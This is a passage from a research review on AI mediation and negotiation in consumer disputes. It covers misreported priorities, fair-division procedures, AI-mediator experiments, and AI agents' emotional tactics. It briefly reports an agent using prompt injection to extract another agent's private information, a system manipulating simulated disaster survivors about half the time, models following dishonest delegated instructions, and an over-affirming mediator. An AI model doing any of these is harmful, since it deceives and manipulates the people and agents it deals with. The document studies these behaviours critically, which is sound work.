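Now suppose the seller falsely claims that refusing the refund is a matter of honor and reports 60 points for it, reducing the other weights in proportion. The mediator would then propose no refund. By the seller's true weights, the lie raises the seller's score from 45.4 to 84.3, while the buyer's score falls from 86 to 29.

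The mediator can't tell this seller from one who sincerely gives the refund 60 points. Ignoring all such claims would mean ignoring the sincere ones too, but if the mediator believes them all, the buyer will soon learn to report 70, and neither side's points will be of much use.

Both sides can still exaggerate their grievances when they answer an AI mediator in confidence, because they know their answers will affect its proposal. A better method has to make lying less rewarding or easier to detect.

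### Fixed budgets and a fairer way to divide

A fixed budget of points is the simplest safeguard. The seller can't call everything a matter of honor, because each point added to the refund has to come from another issue. Suppose the seller takes all 21.1 extra points from the removal of the buyer's review, leaving 9.2. The buyer gave 14 points to keeping the review, so the mediator would now let it stay up. The seller would still gain from the lie, but would finish with 54 points instead of 84.3.

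The budget works better with a different rule for choosing the settlement. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor proposed the Adjusted Winner procedure, which people have used in divorce settlements. Each side divides the same number of points among the contested issues. Each issue first goes to the side that gave it more points. The side that is ahead then gives up part of what it won, starting with the issue where the ratio of the two sides' points is closest to even, until both have the same score.

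Apologies aren't contested here, since each side can receive one. Rescaling the other weights to total 100 gives:

| Contested issue | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| The refund | 65.5 | 45.8 |
| The seller's review | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| The buyer's review | 16.1 | 35.7 |

The buyer wins the refund, worth 65.5 points. The seller wins on both reviews, so the seller's review stays up and the buyer's comes down, for 54.2 points. To even the scores, the buyer gives up about 10% of the refund and keeps about $67, which leaves each side with 58.8 points.

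A dishonest seller can still gain. If the seller knew the buyer's weights and reported 60, 18.5 and 21.5, the refund would fall to about $60. The seller's true score would rise to 63.5, and the buyer's would fall to 52.2. But a seller who doesn't know the buyer's weights takes a risk. A seller who reported 60, 10 and 30 would lose the dispute over the seller's own review and score 55.4, less than with an honest report.

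Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) note in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that a truthful party always gets at least half of its own total value, whatever the other side reports. They also found that when both sides report strategically, with a suitable tie-breaking rule, there is always a pair of reports that neither side could improve on alone, and the resulting settlement has at least three-quarters of the best possible total value.

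This protects an honest buyer much better than the mediator that maximized reported points. But equal budgets treat a heartbroken person and a mildly annoyed one as if they cared equally. The procedure also ignores who was right, so a buyer who invented the whole complaint would still be guaranteed half.

### Checking answers against each other

An AI mediator can also test whether a party's choices match the points they gave each issue. If each dollar of the refund matters equally, the average seller should be willing to refund up to about $58 (30.3 / 38.9 × $75) to have the buyer's review removed. A seller who inflated the refund's weight to 60 and reduced the others in proportion should be willing to refund only about $25. If that seller accepts a deal that trades a $50 refund for removal of the review, the 60 was probably too high.

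The mediator could ask about several such trades during an ordinary conversation, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent. But an inconsistency doesn't prove that someone lied, because people change their minds and many have never thought about what an apology is worth in dollars. The mediator should respond to a mismatch by asking another question. The test also fails for a person with a sacred value, who may sincerely refuse every trade.

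### Making a claim costly

A claim of grievance is more believable if the person gives something up to make it. Suppose the seller says the money doesn't matter but paying a "liar" would be humiliating. The mediator could ask privately whether the seller would give the $75 to a charity of the buyer's choice instead. A seller who only wants to keep the money would refuse, while one who objects to paying the buyer might agree. Some sincere sellers would also refuse, because any payment looks like an admission of guilt.

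An AI mediator could ask a buyer who says an apology is essential to choose between a full refund without one and a smaller refund with one. By the average weights, an apology is worth about $17 of the refund to a buyer, so a buyer who gives up $40 for one probably isn't exaggerating.

Giving up $40 is a much greater sacrifice for some people than for others, so a test that relies on money makes rich people's grievances look stronger. It also means asking someone who may have been cheated to pay for an apology they were already owed. A mediator should use such choices only to learn what matters to a person, and offer them only when the person can refuse without weakening their claim.

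### Asking again after the deal

Yang and Nyarko tested a way to reduce the incentive to lie by changing when the AI questions the parties. In their experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence after they reached a deal, then proposed a revision that replaced the original only if both accepted.

A buyer who urgently needs the domain has good reason to hide the urgency while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can admit the urgency and ask for a quick transfer, and if the revision fails, both sides keep the deal they had. Both sides accepted the AI's revision 87% of the time. The revisions mostly added other terms and rarely changed the price. People who had the AI's help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74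 points higher on a seven-point scale.

The same approach might work for apologies. A buyer and seller could agree on the refund and the reviews first, then privately tell the mediator whether an apology would still matter and what they would be willing to say. If the buyer wanted an apology, the seller could not use that to renegotiate the refund without the buyer's consent, and vice versa.

But the experiment involved a sale in which nobody had wronged anyone, and the participants didn't compete with each other for their bonuses. The method also requires an initial deal, which the angriest parties may never reach. People who expect a second round could hold back issues for it.

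### Looking for evidence of the wrong

None of these methods tests whether the complaint is justified. A party gains nothing by sounding furious to the extent that the settlement depends on what the listing said.

In the jersey dispute, the mediator could ask for the order confirmation, the buyer's screenshot and an archived copy of the page. It could also check circumstantial claims, such as those about price. In the failed dialogue that Rakshit and colleagues reproduce, the seller said a Bryant jersey would have cost at least $3,900, but the buyer had paid $75 for what both sides' instructions called a replica. The mediator could look up what replicas sell for. Hale and Gratch found that their AI mediator asked the parties to support their claims more often than the human volunteers did.

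People can forge evidence such as screenshots, and a large shop usually keeps better records than its customers do. The mediator should ask the side that controls the records to produce them, and shouldn't treat a customer's missing paperwork as proof that the complaint is false.

Evidence also cannot replace the other measures. A screenshot might prove that the listing named Bryant without showing whether the buyer wants an apology or only the money.

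## What AI mediators do with anger and blame

When a mediator knows that a party feels wronged, it can try to calm the party down, propose terms, or get the other side to answer the accusation. In experiments so far, AI mediators have mostly calmed people and proposed terms.

### An AI mediator in the jersey dispute

Hale and Gratch had 164 Americans play the seller in the jersey dispute. The language model GPT-4o always played the buyer, because many human buyers never get angry and the researchers wanted disputes that needed a mediator. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The 50 human mediators were untrained people recruited online, who earned a bonus if the two sides settled. Sellers learned only at the end which of the other participants were AI.

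The AI mediator used two models. After every message, GPT-5 mini read the conversation and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. Its instructions listed reasons to intervene, such as personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstandings and unreasonable demands. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. The AI intervened about seven times per dispute, and the human mediators about six.

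| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Human | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = .53). With groups this small, the results are compatible with an AI mediator lowering the impasse rate by 25 percentage points or raising it by 11, compared with no mediator. All three rates are far above the 19% among pairs of people in KODIS, so the AI buyer was probably a tougher opponent than most people.

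The AI had a clearer effect on the tone of the conversation. Another model scored the emotion in the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. The combined score for anger, fear and sadness, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI's messages. It did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. To check whether sellers would have calmed down anyway, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have intervened in disputes that had no mediator. The score did not fall significantly at those points either.

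The emotional effect is less certain than the combined score suggests. Separate tests of anger and fear narrowly missed significance (p = .07 for each), and human raters' labels for fear hardly matched the model's. Joy and compassion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but this change did not differ significantly from the changes in the other groups.

Hale and Gratch also asked whether the AI helped the two sides find trades that benefited both. When there was more room for such trades (high integrative potential), parties with an AI mediator tended to score more points together than those with a human one, though the difference was marginal (p = .056). The advantage was significant for the sellers' points but not for the buyers'.

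One possible reason is that the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. One human mediator said only that "the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises." In one dispute, the AI suggested that the buyer post a brief apology and that the seller remove the review the same day and give a 20% store credit. Both the AI and the human mediators could see how many points each side had assigned to each issue. Real parties often hide their priorities, so an AI might find fewer trades outside the laboratory.

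The AI's proposal makes an apology one more thing to exchange. If the seller really did change the listing, the buyer would be apologizing, in return for a small credit, to the person who cheated them. In one of the human-mediated disputes, the two sides had agreed on a full refund for the returned jersey. The seller also wanted an apology, which the buyer refused to give "unless you admit your mistake." The seller replied, "I don't negotiate with customers like this," and the talks failed because they could not agree on who was to blame.

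### When to step in and what to say

The same research group had first tested language models on recorded disputes. Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, reported that GPT intervened more often in frustrated disputes and in those that ended in impasse. A longer paper, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), reports that GPT-4 rated the need for a mediator at 5.5 out of 10 on average in disputes that failed and 3.2 in those that settled. Those averages include the final messages, when failure may have been obvious, so they probably overstate how well the model could predict an impasse.

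The researchers then showed 106 people one intervention by the model and one by an untrained person, without saying which was which. The raters chose the model's intervention by 71 votes to 35, but nobody in the dispute had received either message.

In a second study, Hale and colleagues put untrained human mediators into 98 live disputes between a buyer and a seller. The parties settled 81% of the time when the mediator intervened and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could be due to chance. The mediators also had a higher opinion of their help than the buyers and sellers did.

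Afterwards, GPT-4o read the same disputes and marked where it would have intervened. In the half of disputes where the human mediator's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. This is weak evidence that the model's timing was better, because in a calm dispute neither the human nor the model has much reason to intervene, so their timing matches, and the parties would probably have settled anyway. Disputes also failed less often when the human intervened for the same reasons the model would have chosen. Calm disputes are less likely to explain this result, because it excludes disputes in which the human never spoke, but it is still only a correlation.

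*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with human writers on 50 invented disputes, each four messages long. In blind comparisons, raters judged the model's message as good as or better than the human's in 84% of cases. The writers and raters had no training in mediation, and no disputants replied to the messages.

The interventions that the human writers and the model chose are more revealing than the score. From a list of 13, the human writers' favorites included promoting "a productive level of emotional expression," while the model's instead included helping the parties assess their alternatives to a settlement. Human writers also assigned blame more often, which raters disliked.

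In one of the disputes, someone asked for their photo to be taken off social media, and the person who had posted it refused and made fun of them. The human writer told the poster that keeping the photo up was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny. The rater preferred GPT-4o's message, which is more tactful but does not ask the poster to acknowledge the mockery.

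### Simulated disputes

Other researchers have replaced the disputants with language models too, which lets them run thousands of disputes cheaply. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulation on 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. An AI mediator presented the facts and proposed a solution, and AI parties bargained over it. All parties accepted the final proposal in 82% of cases.

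The researchers then rewrote the cases to add or emphasize a particular cause of conflict:

| Cause added to the case | Cases settled |
|---|---|
| Outside events, such as a natural disaster | 68% |
| Legal issues | 61% |
| Conflicting information | 53% |
| Competition over resources | 47% |
| Misconduct by a party | 36% |

Misconduct made settlement least likely and left the simulated parties least satisfied. One would expect this if grievance makes people refuse deals they would otherwise accept. But language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people react to being cheated, so the simulation may only repeat that writing.

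Chen and colleagues also gave the parties different styles of handling conflict. When every party put the others' interests first, 97% of cases settled. An AI judge rated these parties' consensus at 75.5 out of 100, about the same as for parties who worked together to meet everyone's needs (76.3), but they were less satisfied than the second group (53.4 compared with 61.1). Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus." A mediator judged by its settlement rate would score very well in such cases, despite the parties' lower satisfaction.

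Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PROMEDIATE*, found a related problem in simulated negotiations based on Harvard teaching cases. They tested a mediator that looked for emotional trouble, misunderstandings and faulty reasoning. Among competitive parties, agreement rose by 10.7 percentage points with this mediator and 6.8 without one. Among parties who avoided difficult subjects, agreement rose less with the mediator (13.3 points) than without one (17.5 points).

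An AI judge also rated the quality of each intervention, but its ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement grew afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that parties sometimes ignored good advice, and that good mediation can reveal hidden disagreements, which lowers agreement at first. If they are right, a developer who rewards a mediator for quick agreement may teach it to leave grievances unaddressed.

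Li, Alnaibari and colleagues also relied partly on simulated users to test AI messages meant to calm arguments on Reddit (*From Moderation to Mediation*, 2025). Simulations like these can reveal problems worth studying in people, but not whether a person who accepts a deal still feels cheated a month later.

### Agreeing with one side in private

Mediators often meet each party alone before bringing them together. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested an AI in this role on 38 students, who prepared for an imaginary dispute with two roommates about chores, noise and guests. Twenty talked to the AI for about ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator.

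Both groups gained trust in their mediator and confidence in a good outcome for everyone. But the AI affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the professionals, and students often complained that the AI was "too positive." Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (+0.20 on a five-point scale) and less important after talking to a professional (−0.36).

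The groups were small, and the affirmation may not have caused the difference. Still, an AI that tells the buyer and the seller, in separate private chats, that their anger is understandable risks making both more certain that they are right before the joint meeting.

Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how the roommates might see things. In a new group of 22 students, affirming messages fell to 16.8%. The students' trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, perhaps because people like being agreed with. No student in either study went on to negotiate with a roommate, so the effect on settlements is unknown.

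### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator works on political disagreements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, presented the Habermas Machine, which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes a statement that a small group can endorse, in these steps:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
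2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the best ones.
4. The group ranks the finalists and privately criticizes the winner.
5. The system writes new statements in response to the criticism, and the group ranks those.

In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and wrote statements to compete with the AI's, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time. Groups also became less divided after using the system, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions.

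This was a strong result in 2024, but we can learn little about grievance from it. The participants disagreed about public policy but had not wronged each other, and the researchers avoided questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The election also helps less in a dispute between two people, because if the buyer and seller rank the drafts in opposite orders, all the drafts tie.

Some of the same researchers discuss a further limit in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). People who deal only with the mediator may speak more frankly, but they have little chance to build trust or empathy with each other. Tessler and colleagues note that resolving a conflict may depend more on trust and empathy than on agreeing on a text.

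Others object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that designing a discussion to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not propose it. The same paper summarizes Palomo Hernández's argument in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the system's training data, target and method of counting votes all build in a view of what discussion is for. The Habermas Machine gave minorities a fair share of influence on average, and somewhat more than their share after the criticism stage, but *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) seeks guarantees that hold for every group.

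Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, points out that people can agree on a conclusion without understanding each other's reasons. Flechtner's preferred test compares how people rate the considerations behind a question with how they rank the options. The more two people agree on the considerations, the more similar their rankings should be. Groups of AI agents talked as politely as human citizens' assemblies but improved much less in shared reasoning, as measured by this test. The result shows that a courteous discussion isn't proof of mutual understanding, but it does not show that the Habermas Machine fails with human users, because the groups contained no people.

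### Proposing terms or seeking recognition

Human mediators have long disagreed about how far to push for a settlement. In evaluative mediation, the mediator assesses each side's position and proposes terms. Robert Bush and Joseph Folger set out a different approach, transformative mediation, in *The Promise of Mediation* (1994). The approach aims to help the parties regain the confidence to make their own decisions (empowerment) and acknowledge each other's point of view (recognition). A settlement may follow, but the mediator does not press for one.

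In the unresolved dispute over the apology, an evaluative mediator might have proposed that both sides drop the demand, since they had already agreed on the refund. A transformative mediator might have asked the seller what "customers like this" meant, and asked the buyer what admitting the mistake would change. The seller might then have learned that the jersey was for a dying child, and the buyer might have learned that customers had cheated the seller before.

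Hale and Gratch's AI mediator proposed so many trades that they suggest language models may lean towards evaluative mediation. The lean could also come from their instructions, which asked the mediator to help both sides reach a beneficial agreement. Liu and colleagues tested a mediator that could choose a transformative strategy, but this was one of four strategies, and their main results don't separate the four.

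The best evidence for the transformative approach comes from human mediators. In the late 1990s, the United States Postal Service adopted it nationwide for employees' discrimination complaints. Lisa Bingham reported in *Mediation at Work* (2003) that most employees and supervisors were satisfied with the process, and that formal complaints fell after it began. The Postal Service did not assign complaints to mediation at random, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

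Both approaches have drawbacks. A buyer who only wants $75 back may resent a long conversation about the seller's feelings. Proposing terms is faster, but it can make the mediator look partial. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 students worked through a scripted disagreement with an AI mediator. The students found that the mediator softened the disagreement and made it easier to give way, but doubted that a more active AI could stay neutral.

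An AI could begin by asking each party whether they mainly want a quick settlement or an answer from the other side. It can't supply recognition itself, just as it can't apologize on the seller's behalf. It can only ask questions that make recognition more likely and, with permission, pass on the answers.

### Does calming anger resolve a grievance or hide it?

A seller whose messages become calmer may feel less insulted, or may just have stopped mentioning the insult. The emotion scores in Hale and Gratch's experiment can't distinguish between the two, because they measure only what the seller wrote next. A settlement wouldn't show that the seller felt less insulted either. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Hostile Mediators* (2017), Ting Zhang, Francesca Gino and Michael Norton found that people became more willing to agree when the mediator was rude to both of them, apparently because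 the mediator had become a common enemy.

Many professional mediators let people express anger. Hale and Gratch cite a 2014 survey by Kathy Douglas and Clare Coburn in which most mediators said they promote the free expression of emotion. They also quote Cheryl Picard and Janet Siltanen, who call emotion "the pathway to discovering the values that are threatened" in a conflict. On this view, an AI that lowers anger scores as fast as possible may lose the best clue to what the dispute is about. But the survey only shows what mediators believe, and didn't test whether this approach works.

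*The Mediation Alternative* (1991), an article by the law professor Trina Grillo, criticizes the compulsory mediation of child custody disputes in California. Mediators often told parents to look to the future and avoid blame. Grillo argued that this prevents a parent who has been wronged from saying so, and treats a complaint about a broken obligation as a communication problem. Anger can help people recognize that someone has violated their rights and give them the energy to object. Grillo thought women had the most to lose, because many had learned not to show anger and people judged them harshly when they did.

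The anthropologist Laura Nader objected to mediation's effects on society as well as on the parties. She used the term "harmony ideology" for the belief that conflict is bad and agreement good, and argued that it helps the powerful by pacifying people with legitimate complaints. In *No Access to Law* (1980), a study of American consumer complaints, Nader and colleagues argued that handling each complaint separately does not address the cause.

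The objection applies well to an AI mediator for online shopping. Suppose a seller cheats 1,000 customers out of $75 each, and 100 of them complain. The mediator calms all 100 and arranges half refunds, on terms that have both sides remove their reviews. The seller pays back $3,750 and keeps $71,250. Every mediated dispute ends in agreement, but the next customer sees no warning because the reviews are gone.

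Joshua Rosenberg replied to Grillo in *In Defense of Mediation* (1991) that many of these harms come from bad mediation, and that critics should compare mediation with what really happens in court. Courts can also silence people, and a lawsuit over a $75 jersey would cost more than the jersey. Some of the best evidence for this side comes from Robert Emery and colleagues, who randomly assigned separated parents in custody disputes to mediation or the usual legal process. Emery, David Sbarra and Tara Grover report in *Divorce Mediation* (2005) that parents who lived apart from their children had more contact with them twelve years later if the family had mediated. But fathers accounted for most of the extra satisfaction with mediation, which leaves part of Grillo's concern about women unanswered.

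Another reply is that expressing anger often makes it worse. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), Brad Bushman had students hit a punching bag while thinking about someone who had insulted their work. They became angrier and more aggressive than students who sat quietly. But hitting a punching bag gives the other person no chance to admit a mistake, so the experiment is much weaker evidence against letting people accuse someone who has to answer than against letting them rage.

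An AI can also make a conversation more civil without pushing people to concede. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but neither changed their mind about the policy. The study looked at political opinions, which aren't the same as grievances.

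The critics are therefore right only about calming that removes the accusation as well as the anger. An AI mediator can ask the buyer to stop calling the seller a crook and still keep the accusation, "You changed the listing after I paid," which the seller can answer with evidence, an explanation or an admission. An AI that replies only with "I understand this is frustrating" and a proposed refund removes the accusation along with the insult.

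A developer could check for this by counting how many of the accusations in a dispute the other side answers before the mediator proposes terms. The developer could also ask the parties a few weeks later whether they still feel wronged, to see whether the calm lasted. To meet Nader's objection, a marketplace would also have to search across its cases for sellers who repeatedly attract the same complaint, and tell customers at the start that it will still do this if they settle privately.

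## Emotional tactics, manipulation and the rules against it

An AI that can calm an angry seller can also use emotion to win concessions from one. It can feign fury at a fair offer or falsely claim that its client is heartbroken. An AI negotiator has an incentive to do this because its job is to get its principal a better deal. An AI mediator has one too if its developer rewards it for settling cases quickly.

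### Why anger can win concessions

Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead ran the best-known experiments on anger as a bargaining tool and published them in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004). In the first, described in van Kleef's *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), 128 students in Amsterdam each tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones, bargaining over price, warranty and service contract. The buyer was a computer program that made everyone the same series of offers, though the students thought it was another student.

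Three times during the six rounds, the students saw a note about the buyer's next planned offer, supposedly without the buyer knowing they could read it. For some students, the first note began, "This offer makes me really angry." Others read that the buyer was happy with the offer, and a third group saw only the plan. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to the student. Between the first round and the last, students lowered their demands by an average of 210 points when the buyer was angry, 173 when the buyer showed no emotion and 122 when the buyer was happy.

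Students facing an angry buyer reported feeling angrier themselves, but they conceded more instead of becoming stubborn. A second experiment suggested that people took the anger as a sign of how little the buyer would accept, and lowered their demands to avoid an impasse. When the buyer was already making large concessions, the anger had no effect.

The design made anger look safer than it usually is, because the buyer kept improving its offers whatever its mood and never walked out. The students also believed they were reading private feelings, so they had little reason to suspect a tactic. Even so, they rated their impression of the angry buyer at 1.68 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the happy buyer.

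People seem to respond to a machine's anger in much the same way. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch repeated the phone sale with 150 people who knew they were facing a computer agent (*The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, 2011). The agent showed emotion through typed sentences or an animated face. People conceded 151 points to the angry agent, 100 to the neutral one and 48 to the happy one. Only the difference between the angry and happy agents was statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that an angry agent does better than a neutral one.

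Whether anger works also depends on the counterpart's alternatives. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites an experiment by Marwan Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens in which anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives to a deal. A jersey buyer who can ask the card company to reverse the payment has a good alternative, and may close the chat if the agent acts angry.

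### Anger in disputes, and anger that looks fake

Nobody in the phone sale had wronged anyone, and *Interpersonal Effects of Emotions in Morally charged Negotiations* points out that most findings in favor of anger come from bargaining over things with no moral or sentimental significance. Fieke Harinck and van Kleef found in *Be Hard on the Interests and Soft on the Values* (2012) that anger provoked retaliation when the conflict was about values. In the eBay mediations that Friedman and colleagues studied, anger made a resolution less likely.

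One reason may be the target of the anger. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) separated anger at an offer from anger at the person who made it, and only anger at the offer won concessions. Anger at a price gives the other side information about the price, while anger at the person is an attack. In a dispute it is hard to express one without the other. If the seller offers half the refund because the buyer is supposedly half to blame, the buyer's anger at the offer is also anger at the accusation.

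Software that helps people sound tougher has not done well either. Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026), in *AI-Based Writing Assistants for Emotional Tone*, had people write messages about the terms of a bicycle repair, then advised them to sound either friendlier or more assertive. Another 408 people in Britain read the original and revised messages. The friendlier revisions gave readers a better impression of the sender. More negative revisions did not win concessions, and readers were more willing to concede after messages that seemed less negative. But the readers didn't have to reach a deal, so a tough message carried no threat.

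Anger also has to seem sincere. In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef compared anger that negotiators worked up from a real memory with anger they only put on. In one of the experiments, described in the Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations*, people watched a video of a negotiator making an offer. They demanded less of a negotiator who seemed really angry than of a neutral one, but more of one who seemed to be faking. Hideg et al. (2017) found this backlash among people who are uncomfortable with contradictions, but not among those who accept them easily.

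This is a problem for an AI agent because many people will assume that any anger it shows is an act. Its best chance of seeming sincere is to report a person's anger, for example, by saying "The buyer is angry that you called them a fraud." The buyer can confirm whether that is true.

Faking anger also affects the person who does it. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which faked anger gained little in the talks, then produced real anger and a lasting loss of trust. Campagna, Mislin and Bottom, in *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust*, found that people who used anger as a tactic felt guilty afterwards. WashU's *It doesn't pay to play angry when negotiating*, a university news article, reports that in one of the studies, people who had faked anger later gave their counterpart $30.41 out of $50, compared with about $22 from those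 who had acted happy or neutral. If an AI agent does the faking, its principal may never read the messages, and so may feel no guilt.

### Warm and dominant agents in the MIT competition

The experiments described so far measured how people respond. In much of the newest research, AI agents negotiate with each other instead, which is also starting to happen in business. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals.

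In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents then negotiated with each other 180,098 times, mostly over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental or a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and showing empathy) and dominance (being forceful and pushing one's own interests).

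Warm agents earned more overall, but only because they reached more deals. When Vaccaro and colleagues counted only negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. In a hypothetical example, a warm agent that reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations, at 50 points each, averages 45 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that reaches a deal in 70%, at 60 points each, averages 42.

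Dominant agents, by contrast, got better terms when they reached a deal, especially when price was the only issue, but they had longer conversations and more impasses. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that warmth and dominance interfered with each other, so a designer may be able to combine a friendly manner with firm demands.

The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the deals. The participants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for a warm agent may have written better instructions in other ways. The agents' counterparts were also language models, which may be unusually receptive to thanks and compliments. Vaccaro and Curhan say the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to an AI's manner as they would to a person's. They also cite a study in which warmth hurt human negotiators haggling over a price. Curhan told Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in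 AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

One of the agents that claimed the most value used a cruder method called prompt injection. It slipped instructions into its messages to try to make the other agent reveal its private information. The method exploits language models' built-in tendency to follow instructions, whereas a human seller would just find such a message strange.

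### Agents with an assigned emotion

In *Deal Me Maybe* (August 2026), Luca, Singh and Lepri also used only AI agents. They told buyer and seller agents to be angry, fearful, sad, surprised, happy or neutral, and had them bargain over 350 real products in every combination of moods. The five models they used are all well behind today's best.

| Buyer's assigned emotion | Ended in a deal | Average discount when there was a deal |
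|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Anger | 0.4% | Too few deals to say |

The deal rates look low partly because no valid deal was possible in half of the negotiations. Luca and colleagues gave the buyers in that half a budget below the seller's minimum price, to test whether the agents would respect their limits. An agent that closed every valid deal and no others would have scored 50%.

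Relative to the list price, sellers cut their prices almost three times as fast for angry buyers as for happy ones. But the angry buyers rejected 87% of the negotiations outright, usually after a few rounds. In the Amsterdam experiment, the buyer's offers were fixed in advance, and the anger was expressed in a sentence attached to them. Here the instruction to be angry also changed what the buyer would accept. A principal who tells an agent to sound angry may therefore get one that turns down good offers.

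Luca and colleagues also told the angry agents to respond firmly and resist discount requests, which is odd advice for a buyer and might have caused some of the rejections. But angry buyers did just as badly when given only the word "anger."

### An agent that chooses its emotions

Long, Liu and Xu (2026), in *EmoMAS*, went further in April with a system that picks a new emotion for every message. It first labels the emotion in the other side's last message. Three components then recommend a response: one uses a table of payoffs for pairs of emotions, one learns from what has worked so far, and one judges which emotion would be psychologically plausible. The system gives each possible emotion e the score

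w₁c₁(e) + w₂c₂(e) + w₃c₃(e)

where each c is a component's confidence in the emotion, and each w is how reliable that component has been. It then writes a message that expresses the emotion with the highest score.

Suppose a debt-collection agent gives its components weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If their confidence in sadness is 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, sadness gets a weighted score of 0.47. If their confidence in a neutral tone is 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, neutral gets 0.33. The agent will write to the debtor in a sad tone because sadness scores higher, and the formula doesn't take into account whether anyone is sad.

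Long and colleagues tested the system in simulated talks with debtors, surgical patients, disaster survivors and students who wouldn't go to bed. With GPT-4o-mini as the negotiator, the system raised the success rate from 25% to 65% with disaster survivors, but only from 90% to 100% with debtors. With surgical patients, it did slightly worse than the plain model (84% against 86%).

Long and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge how often the agents used deceptive or coercive tactics on survivors who were themselves applying pressure. The manipulation rate was 51% for the full system, 42% for the plausibility component alone, and 62% and 56% for the other two components. They call this a favorable balance, but most injured people would be alarmed by a rescue robot that manipulated them half the time. The comparison leaves out the plain model, so it doesn't show whether choosing emotions strategically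 makes manipulation more common. The system has only been tested against other language models, not real debtors or survivors.

### Letting an agent do the unpleasant part

People may allow an agent to use tactics they would be ashamed to use themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned more money. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75% were honest. When they only set the machine a goal on a range from accuracy to profit, no more than 16% chose full honesty.

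Language models also carried out plainly dishonest instructions more often than human agents given the same instructions. The most effective safeguard was to forbid that particular kind of cheating in the instructions, but a dishonest principal has no reason to do that.

These experiments did not involve negotiation, and misreporting a die roll has no visible victim. But "get me the best deal you can" is a similarly vague goal, and it lets a principal benefit from a lie without asking for one.

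Negotiation studies are more encouraging. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (2018) that people who programmed an agent to bargain for them were fairer than people who bargained directly, perhaps because programming the agent required them to think about their choices in advance. But in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020), Johnathan Mell and colleagues found that people were more willing to have an agent deceive on their behalf after a bad experience with a harsh negotiator.

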